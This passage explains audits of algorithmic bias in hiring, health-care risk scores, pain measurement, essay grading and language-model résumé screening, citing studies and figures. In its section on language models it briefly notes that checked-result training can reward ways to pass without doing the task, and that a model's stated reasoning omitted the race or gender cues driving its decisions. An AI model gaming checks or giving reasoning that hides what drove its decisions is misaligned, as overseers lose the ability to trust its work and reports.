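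The first model selects applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second adds a bonus for applicants unlike the people already in the data, so that the company learns more from each interview. Computer scientists call this trade-off between using what one knows and learning more a bandit problem, because a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", has to decide whether to stay with the best one so far or try the others.

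### How the exploration bonus works

The second model's score is

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × *B*

*B* measures how unusual the applicant's features are in the training data. With a single feature *x*, the formula is

*B* = |*x* − average of *x*| / √(sum of squared deviations of *x* from its average)

Suppose the only feature is whether somebody studied theatre, with *x* = 1 for yes and 0 for no. The company has interviewed 2,500 people, of whom 100 studied theatre, so the average of *x* is 0.04 and the squared deviations from it add up to 96. For a theatre graduate, *B* is 0.96/√96, or 0.098, and the bonus is 1.96 times that, about 0.19. For anybody else, the bonus is about 0.01.

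| | Predicted chance of being hired | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre graduate, 100 interviewed so far | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Other applicant at that time | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Theatre graduate, after 300 more interviews, if the company has hired 3% of the 400 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Other applicant at that time | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The first model would choose the other applicant, because 0.12 is more than 0.09. The second selects the theatre graduate for an interview, since the graduate may be better than the small sample suggests. For a rare feature, *B* is close to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of people with that feature the company has interviewed, so quadrupling the interviews roughly halves the bonus. If the extra interviews go badly, the model stops favouring theatre graduates. If 9% of the 400 had been hired, their score would be 0.18 and the model would keep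 selecting them for interviews.

The real calculation uses many features at once, including education, work history, race and sex. Members of a minority group benefit when the company has interviewed few people like them, although the model has no rule that favours minority groups.

### What the two hiring models would have done

Li and colleagues trained both models on applicants from 2016 and 2017 and had them choose among those from 2018 and early 2019, selecting as many people as the recruiters had. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants in that later period.

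| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Women's share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Model without the bonus | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with the bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

By these estimates, both models would find far more people the company wanted to hire. The first would cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the second would more than double it. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and sex from the second model, the share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. They also gave the first model a quota matching the applicant pool, but only about 10% of the people it selected would have been hired. Li and colleagues think this was because the quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, so the model had to choose minority candidates at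 a fixed rate even when the best ones applied at other times.

Bias reversal, which could have made the first model favour the groups that recruiters selected less often, requires recruiters to have useful information that the data lack. These recruiters apparently had none. The company assigned applicants to them at random, and the applicants whom strict recruiters selected did no better at interview than those whom lenient ones selected.

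The shares by race and sex are reliable because they come from records of every applicant. Many of the applicants the models chose were never interviewed, so the hiring rates are not reliable. Li and colleagues assumed that those applicants would have done as well as interviewed applicants with the same recorded features. That assumption is more plausible for recruiters, who worked only from online applications and never met anyone, than it would be for a judge, who sees the defendant.

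The researchers also used a method that doesn't need this assumption, which looks at applicants who got an interview only because they happened to have a lenient recruiter. The company hired 8.5% of these applicants with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with low scores. Given the reported standard errors, this 2.2-point gap could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger among all interviewed applicants, where no outcomes are missing. Li and colleagues compared the top half as ranked by the exploring model with the top half as ranked by a model of the recruiters' choices. The company hired 16.6% of those only the exploring model put in its top half and 6.3% of those only the recruiter model did. The models probably rank applicants better than the recruiters do, but the increase from 10% to about 30% is uncertain.

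Another weakness of the label is that being hired, though an outcome of the résumé screen, is also a decision by the company's interviewers and managers. Black and Hispanic people made up less than 5% of hires, so they were less likely than others to be hired after an interview. That might reflect their performance, or it might reflect bias among the people making offers, which the first model would then have learned. Li and colleagues accept this and claim only that the models improve on the recruiters by the company's own standard. Exploration leads to more interviews for people from a group, but that doesn't help if the model learns from unfair interview results.

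The company had performance ratings for too few employees to settle the question. Among 180 rated employees, those whom recruiters were more likely to select were less likely to get a top rating, while the models' scores mostly had weak positive relationships with ratings. All 180 had passed both the recruiters' screen and the interviews, so even these results are hard to interpret.

In theory, the main advantage of exploring is faster learning, but neither model showed clear signs of learning in the 16 months of real data. Li and colleagues therefore ran simulations in which applicants from one group gradually became much better. The exploring model detected the change sooner, especially when the other model rarely selected applicants from that group. When applicants from a minority group became worse instead, the exploring model sharply reduced the number it selected from that group, which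 a quota would not have done.

### Questions that need an experiment

Existing records can show whom a model would select and whether it ranks people better among those with known outcomes. Where cases are assigned to lenient and strict decision-makers roughly at random, records can also give some information about people near the borderline. They contain much less about people no decision-maker would have selected. In *Hiring as Exploration*, the model could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. For example, if it selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it received only five results.

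Records made before an organisation adopts a model also can't show how people will react to it. Kleinberg and colleagues say the actual effects of their bail model can't be known without pilot schemes, since judges might overrule it well or badly. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that recruiters have less reason to pay attention as their AI improves, so a better model could lead to worse decisions overall. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) describes two University of Washington studies of people working with biased recommendations. If people follow such advice as often as the headline suggests, having a human make the final decision offers little protection against bias.

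Applicants may also respond to how they are assessed. In a field experiment on AI assessment in recruitment, Avery and co-authors found that using AI narrowed the gap between women's and men's application completion rates. Survey answers suggested that some women had expected human assessors to be biased. Assessors rated women lower than men when they did not see the applicants' AI scores, and this gap closed when they did. An analysis of past applications would have missed the effect on completion rates, because assessors never judged the women who gave up halfway.

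Random assignment can't correct a biased measure. If interviewers or supervisors underrate one group, an experiment that uses their ratings will accurately estimate which method selects the people they prefer.

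## Audits in medicine, essay grading and hiring

Anyone auditing a system already in use needs something to compare its outputs with. Hospitals are good places for such audits because they keep bills, diagnoses, blood test results and sometimes patients' own ratings of their pain, so researchers can check one measure of a patient against another. An employer that has only supervisors' ratings can't make this comparison.

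### Ranking patients by predicted cost

Many American health systems run care programs for patients with complex needs, with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) examines one of the largest. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the paper in their university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

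Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients in the top 3% qualified for the program automatically. For others in the top 45%, the hospital gave each patient's doctor some background information and asked the doctor to consider enrolling the patient.

The features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. This choice seemed reasonable because sicker people usually cost more, insurers record costs precisely, and one aim of the program was to save money.

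### Health at equal risk scores

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need equally well for both groups. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Among patients with equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia. Their level of HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate from earlier research that a difference of that size is associated with 30% higher mortality.

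The same comparison using costs gives quite a different result. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. The software therefore predicted cost, its label, about equally well for both groups, and an auditor who had only the bills would have found almost nothing wrong.

The two results are consistent because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient with five conditions could therefore have the same predicted cost, and the same score, as a white patient with four. Comparing average costs would also have hidden this gap. Black patients cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540), but they also had more active conditions (1.9 against 1.2).

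All these patients had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on other obstacles to care, such as transport, childcare and jobs that make appointments hard to attend. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. The hospital's data can't separate these causes, but Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they were getting care late.

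### Who would qualify without the bias

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers started with the patients who qualified automatically, 17.7% of whom were Black. They replaced the healthier white patients in this group with sicker Black patients from below the threshold until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

A real system probably couldn't achieve this much, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, whereas a model has to predict them. A second experiment gives a better idea of what a developer could do. The researchers trained three new models on the same features, again without race, and changed only the label. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients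 whom each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Even a hospital that cared mainly about money would have lost little by the change. Programs like this save money by preventing emergencies, and the patients found by the model trained on chronic conditions had almost as much avoidable cost as those found by the model trained on total cost. The model trained on avoidable cost did better than either, so total cost was a poor label for the program's financial aim as well as its medical one.

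Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, so they had the chance to correct for the bias in the scores, but their involvement did little to offset it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random from among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Doctors weren't responsible for the whole shortfall, since enrolment also depended on practical matters, such as which clinic a patient attended.

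### The developer's response

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the software's developer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The new label included health, so some improvement on this measure was to be expected, but the size of the drop suggests that most of the problem came from the original label.

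When the article appeared, the two sides were working together, without payment, on a better measure of health for a future version. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025), a set of MIT lecture slides, ends its account at the same point. Neither account establishes whether hospitals used a corrected version or whether other developers changed their labels. Predicting cost was a widespread practice, and in 2016 the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten leading tools by how well they did it.

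### Recorded diagnoses as labels

Predicting illness instead of cost may not remove the bias, because hospitals don't record illness directly. A stroke gets into the records only if the patient goes to hospital, a doctor suspects a stroke and orders a scan, and somebody enters the diagnosis. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer made this point in 2017 with a model that predicted strokes among emergency patients. Some of its best predictors, such as accidental injuries and sinusitis, have no obvious connection with strokes but are common in the records of people who see doctors often. Those people are more likely to be diagnosed if they have a stroke.

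If doctors miss more cases in one group, a model trained on their records will rate that group as healthier than it is. A hospital that uses the model to decide whom to test will then miss even more of the group's cases.

The count of chronic conditions in the cost study came from such records. If Black patients were less likely to get a diagnosis for the same illness, the real gap in health was larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. The blood tests are useful because they don't depend on a doctor's opinion, although a result exists only if somebody ordered the test. A model trained on recorded conditions should be much fairer to Black patients than the cost model was, but it would still underestimate how sick people are if they seldom see a doctor.

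### Knee X-rays and reported pain

Another option is to ask patients, as Pierson and colleagues (2021) did in a study of knee arthritis discussed in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022). Radiologists usually rate arthritis from an X-ray with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a scale developed in a white British population in the 1950s or 1960s. Black patients in the United States report more pain than white patients with the same grade. Surgeons rely partly on the grade when deciding who should have a knee replacement, so a patient whose grade is too low may get opioids instead.

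The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes how Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee. The patients were aged 45 to 79 and had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. The researchers trained the network on 2,877 of them and tested it on another 1,295. The most important label was the patient's score on a questionnaire about pain during everyday movements, but they also trained the network to predict 19 features that radiologists look for.

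The researchers then measured how much of the racial gap in pain each severity score explained. For example, if Black patients report 10 points more pain on average, but 9.1 points more among patients with the same grade, the grade explains 9% of the gap. The radiologists' grades explained 9% (95% confidence interval, 3% to 16%), while the network's score explained 43%. A model trained to imitate the radiologists could at best have reproduced their grades exactly, and would then also have explained 9%. According to HealthITAnalytics' *Deep Learning Approach May Reduce Knee Pain Disparities*, the grades explained only 16% of the gap in pain by income and 8% of the gap by education.

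The network's predictions also accounted for less of the racial gap when the researchers removed all the Black patients from the training data than when they removed the same number of other patients at random.

### Whether reported pain is an unbiased measure

Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, says in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) that "we show the pain is, in fact, in the knee, not somewhere else". The argument is that a network given only X-rays could not predict the extra pain if it came from stress or a hard life. This is persuasive for part of the gap. But 57% of the gap remained, which could come from damage that X-rays don't show or from causes outside the knee. Grote and Keeling also point out that the researchers don't explain how the features in the X-rays cause pain, and that it isn't clear which features the network uses.

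Another possible explanation is that the network relies on proxies. An X-ray may reveal traits that correlate with a patient's race or income, such as body weight, and a network trained to predict pain will use any that improve its predictions. In principle, it could predict more pain for some groups without having found any extra damage. Testing whether the score also predicts differences in pain among people of the same race would help distinguish the two explanations.

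People may also use the pain scale differently. If one group tends to give higher numbers for the same sensation, a label based on patients' reports favours that group, and no blood test can check for this. The usual alternative, clinicians' judgment, also has known faults. Grote and Keeling cite research in which clinicians wrongly believed that Black people are less sensitive to pain, an error that patients' own reports avoid.

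A patient's own account of pain is about as good a label as anyone can get for decisions about pain relief. It is a weaker label for decisions about knee surgery, where the target is how much an operation would help, because someone whose pain comes mainly from stress may gain little from a new joint. Pain after surgery would be a better label, but hospitals know it only for patients who had the operation, and surgeons chose many of those patients partly by their grades.

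The researchers acknowledge that their network might be less accurate for white patients. Grote and Keeling argue that a hospital could still use it, as long as doctors' final diagnoses are fair to both groups. Fairness would then depend heavily on the doctors, and those in the cost study corrected very little.

### Essay scoring

Essay-scoring software imitates human graders on a very large scale. Developers take essays that people have already marked, measure features such as length, vocabulary and grammatical errors, and find the weights that best reproduce the marks. They then judge the software by how closely its scores match those of human graders, often checking whether the match is about as close as that between two human graders.

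Brent Bridgeman and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service, which runs the TOEFL and GRE admissions tests, compared its essay-grading software with human graders in 2012. The scores were very similar for most groups. One exception was writers from mainland China, who got higher scores from the software than from people. A perfect copy of the graders would have given every group the same average as they did, so the copying must have introduced the difference.

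Essay-grading software can score a group too high or too low even if the human graders it learned from are completely fair. Suppose the graders mark only the quality of the argument, on a six-point scale, while the software can measure only length. Across all essays, scores rise by half a point for every extra 100 words, because people with more to say write more. If one group has learned to pad its essays and writes 60 words more than others do for work of the same quality, the software will score its essays 0.3 points too high. A group that writes concisely will lose marks in the same way.

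Agreement statistics are a poor way to find such errors. If the software typically differs from a grader by 0.6 points, the average squared difference is about 0.36. Marking a tenth of writers 0.3 points too low would account for only 0.009 of that (a tenth of 0.3 squared), or 2.5%. Removing this bias completely would barely improve the agreement, so a developer would have to compare average scores group by group to find it.

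Even then, a difference between the software and the graders doesn't show which of them is wrong. Graders may mark down an unfamiliar style, and software that ignores style would not copy that bias. To find out, the developer would need the essays marked more carefully, for example by a panel that takes its time and knows nothing about the writers.

The GRE used the software's score only to check a human grader's score, so the differences had little effect on people's results. Virginia Tech's two-point threshold for calling in a second human reader should catch large errors on single essays, but would seldom catch a half-point bias against a whole group.

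### Selection-rate audits and error-rate audits

A selection-rate audit compares how often each group gets the favourable decision. An error-rate audit compares how often the decisions are wrong for each group. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) sets out common formulas for both:

disparate impact ratio = selection rate of the disadvantaged group ÷ selection rate of the privileged group

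statistical parity difference = selection rate of the disadvantaged group − selection rate of the privileged group

equal opportunity difference = true positive rate of the disadvantaged group − true positive rate of the privileged group

For the panel in the earlier example, the ratio of selection rates is 0.75, the difference in selection rates is −15 percentage points, and the equal opportunity difference is −13 percentage points. A list of the panel's decisions is enough to calculate the first two, but the third also requires knowing who would have done well.

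Error-rate audits can also disagree. Loftus, Russell and others describe the dispute over COMPAS, the criminal risk score, in a reading included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader. The news organisation ProPublica showed that the score's error rates differed by race. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending for everyone. Both can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It then wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who don't reoffend (20%), but only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%).

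The cost-based health software would have passed both kinds of audit. Its predictions matched later costs for both races. Black patients made up 11.9% of the hospital sample and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so they qualified about 1.6 times as often as white patients. An audit of selection rates would have suggested that the software favoured them. The researchers found the bias only when they compared the scores with a measure of need other than cost.

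### The Stanford audit of hiring software

Employers rarely have a second measure of their applicants, so audits of hiring software mostly compare selection rates. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest studies of such software in actual use. It covers 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made between December 2018 and December 2022. They applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all customers of the vendor pymetrics.

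Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each customer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 people currently doing the job from random profiles in its database. Applicants who scored above 0.5 got a recommendation. For the average position, 58% of applicants did. The researchers expect that employers rejected most of the others without a person looking at them.

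The models are trained to distinguish current employees in a role from a random set of other profiles. Who is a current employee depends on the employer's earlier decisions about whom to hire and keep, so the models imitate past hiring. The other profiles aren't marked to show whom the employer rejected. If an employer had hired few people from some group, and that group tended to play the games differently, the model could inherit the pattern. The company tried to prevent this by adjusting each model to remove group differences before use. Outside researchers funded by the company inspected seven models and confirmed that it had made these adjustments.

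Taken together, the results look acceptable. Among applicants who stated their race, the software recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The Black rate is 90% of the white rate, above the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule. An earlier analysis by pymetrics's own researchers had reached the same conclusion.

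### Results for each position

American guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for every position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only if a group's selection rate broke the rule and the gap was statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant gaps by chance, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

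| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. Differences between men and women were rare. But when the researchers looked at race and sex together, they found that 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

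Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains how averages can hide bias in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. A model might select too many people from a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each kind of job. The model recommends 80 of the Black applicants for the warehouse jobs and 40 for the finance jobs, and 60 of the white applicants for each. Overall, it recommends 60% of both groups, but in finance it recommends Black applicants at only two thirds the rate of white applicants.

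Grouping the positions by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering had ratios below the 0.8 threshold, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and each figure covers ten positions or fewer. In computing and mathematics, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, although one position in six showed adverse impact against them.

### What the hiring audit can't establish

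The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were, so they can't say whether the people the software turned down would have done the job well, or whether the models were good at finding suitable people. Under American law, adverse impact is enough to justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

They also could not trace the cause. The models may have inherited bias from the employers' choice of current staff, the games may measure something that differs between groups for other reasons, or pymetrics may have adjusted its models on people unlike those who later applied. Telling these explanations apart would require the training data and some independent record of performance. The results cover one company's games up to 2022, so they may not apply to software that reads résumés.

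A study by Patrick Kline and colleagues, which Bommasani and colleagues use for comparison, kept applicants' qualifications equal by sending out 83,000 invented applications. It found discrimination against distinctively Black names in about 7% of jobs. That figure and the 10.6% measure different things. Kline and colleagues could not see how the employers made their decisions. The Stanford team had the software's decisions but did not know how qualified the applicants were.

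### Rejection by every employer

The two datasets also differ in how often people fail everywhere they apply. Of the people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% got no recommendation, and of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4% (about 20 people) got none. At every number of applications, these shares were higher than they would be if the decisions for each position were independent. In Kline's data, where employers used many different methods, the number who failed everywhere was about what it would be if the decisions were independent.

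One reason is that pymetrics reused the results of an applicant's games for 330 days, so a poor performance counted against them at every employer they tried. Separate human screeners are inconsistent, so an applicant rejected by one may get past the next. Automation removes some of that inconsistency, as it did for the panel in the earlier example.

Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the models. Each applicant was recommended by at least 52 models, so none was unsuitable for every job. But in a simulation where people applied only to the kinds of job that similar applicants had chosen, they needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected every time below one in a thousand. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

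### Required audits and access to data

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's official example of the audit calculation appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers. The pymetrics software would have passed an audit that merged data this way.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) cites a survey of 391 employers in which only 5% had posted an audit. Of the posted audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.80. These ratios could mean that the tools are fair, but they could also reflect averaging or the absence of audits from employers with worse results, since employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law applies to them.

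*Applied and Filtered*, an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, also found that totals can hide disparities. Women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those who found jobs, not a significant difference. But in shortlisting, the disparate impact ratio between the sexes was 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.76 for full-time jobs. The researchers argue that such gaps between totals and details are "the rule, not the exception". Two audits are too few to establish that, though both suggest that auditors should examine each job and each stage separately.

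Auditing hiring systems requires data that companies rarely share. Pymetrics agreed to give the Stanford team data and had no power to veto the findings. The researchers worry that their results will discourage other companies from sharing theirs, and they want legislators to consider requiring access. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants about race, and only 40% of applicants stated theirs, so the audit could test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants.

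## Tests of language models trained on human text and ratings

Pymetrics trained its models on data about each employer's own staff. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has usually not been trained on an employer's past decisions, but the employer can still give it a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. Any bias in its answers comes from the wording of the request or from the model's general training, in which developers train it to imitate human text, give answers people approve of and pass automatic checks.

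### Three kinds of label

Training starts with a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. The model learns to predict each word (strictly, each word fragment) from the words before it, so the label is whatever the writer put next. Like the ideal imitator of the panel, it learns how likely each continuation is. If people call women "caring" more often than they call men that, the model learns that the word is more likely after a woman's name. Developers then train the model further on sample answers. This is imitation too, since OpenAI's account of the step refers to "ideal responses written by humans", as Willison quotes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

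Next, people pick the answer they prefer from each pair. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model until its answers get high predicted ratings. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its labels record whether somebody liked an answer, not whether the answer was true or helped anyone.

For some tasks, software can check the result, for example by running a program on test cases or verifying each step of a formal proof. Training then rewards the answers that pass, so the model learns to maximise a performance measure that the developer has stated explicitly.

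| Stage | Label | Where bias or error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text and sample answers | What a person wrote | Prejudices and misconceptions in the writing |
| Human feedback | Which answer a person preferred | Weaknesses in how people judge answers |
| Checked results | Pass or fail | Ways to pass without doing the task |

### Tests with matched applications

Researchers test whether a model treats groups differently by giving it applications that differ only in a name or another sign of group membership. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied the design of Patrick Kline's field experiment with employers. They took 6,006 real American job adverts and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.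 Fourteen models then answered yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

The only model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names (95% confidence interval 1.82 to 2.43). The gap among human employers in Kline's experiment was 1.6 points. None of the 13 models released between 2024 and April 2026 significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though the two smallest gaps would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

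Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found almost no bias in either direction. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction. The models shortlisted 56% of job applicants, and the rates for Black and White names differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Ratings on a five-point scale were about 0.05 points higher for Black names, but this difference was not significant after correction. When the researchers planted biases to test their method, it measured a gap of half a place in the rankings almost exactly, but could not reliably detect gaps of a tenth of a place or less.

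Other tests have found mixed or opposite patterns. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) had OpenAI's GPT score résumés from 0 to 100. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT scored about 361,000 résumés in that test and gave higher marks to women but lower marks to Black men.

Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate applicants' salaries. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, and told each model to act as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Average estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions across all ten combinations of model and role. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent.

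The male and female versions differed in wording as well as name, with words like "decisive" in the men's résumés and "empathetic" in the women's. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test on 300 résumés that used the same wording for men and women. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

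### Why the results conflict

The tests used different questions as well as different models. A salary estimate is partly a prediction of what employers pay, and employers pay men more on average. A model that has learned this from its training text could give men higher estimates and still recommend women for interview more often.

Test results also depend on which sign of group membership a prompt contains. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used over 14.8 million prompts. Different signs of the same group changed the models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped, so both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on which sign the researchers chose. In another experiment, which Keita and colleagues cite, models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African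 American English, a bias that a test using only names would miss.

Irrelevant details of a test can affect results as much as race does. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four candidates, the one listed first gained about a tenth of a place on average, which roughly matched or exceeded the largest difference between groups.

Measuring differences in standard deviations can also mislead. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares résumés with names against nameless copies and reports some differences of more than two standard deviations. According to the paper, such figures can arise because a model gives nearly the same score every time. If a résumé's scores have a standard deviation of half a point out of 100, a one-point difference counts as two standard deviations, although few employers would notice it.

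An average gap near zero, however, can hide many changed decisions. In the study by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two applicants in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or 15%. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points. Some of them have nothing to do with race, since swapping one White name for another would probably change some answers too. But an applicant who loses an interview because of a name is not helped when another applicant gains one.

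*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found a similar instability in nearly a million résumé summaries by four models. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same when the name changed, but the praise and criticism varied slightly, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, this variation made decisions less stable without consistently harming one group. An audit that compares average selection rates could easily miss this instability.

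### Adding realistic job details

Most of these tests give the model little more than a résumé and a short instruction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested requests that looked more like a real employer's. They used résumés from people in information technology and always included an instruction not to discriminate.

With a simple request, the models showed almost no bias. Adding Meta's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page led GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash to recommend Black applicants for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than otherwise identical White applicants. For Mistral Small, a smaller model, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was the cause, but removing it made little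 difference.

Asking the three larger models to reason step by step before answering removed the gap. The gap returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. An employer that tests a model with one form of request and uses another in practice could therefore get quite different results.

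The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias, just as a human panel's rejection letters might not. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name suggested a different race or gender, and the reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Removing names did not remove the bias, because colleges acted as proxies for race. Some of the models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically black colleges, over applicants linked to Georgetown or Emory.

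Altering the models' internal calculations worked better. A language model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks found one direction in those numbers that separated Black names from white ones, and another that separated men from women. They then moved every applicant's numbers to the midpoint along both directions, which left the model with less information about race and gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. The method also worked on the college proxies, which had not been used to find the directions. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. It also requires access to the model's internals, which most employers don't have.

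### Inheritance from text and its limits

Knowing that a language model was trained on text from a prejudiced society is not enough to predict which group it will favour. If models simply inherited the prejudices in human writing, they would probably favour white people and men. GPT-3.5-turbo did, and the results for salaries and dialect also fit this account, but the interview decisions of most later models do not.

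Gao and colleagues suggest that the later stages of training first reversed the bias and then, in some models, removed it. This is plausible, since developers have tried to stop models from discriminating, and those efforts could overshoot. But Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare any model before and after those stages. Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal can't explain the result, because these models did not learn from the outcomes of people employers had selected.

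Matched applications show only how a model responds to the detail that changes, so a model can pass the test and still disadvantage a group through other features. Suppose a model marks down everyone with a gap in their employment, as past recruiters did, and such gaps are more common among women. The male and female versions of a résumé would lose the same number of points, so the test would show no bias, even though the penalty would affect women more often.

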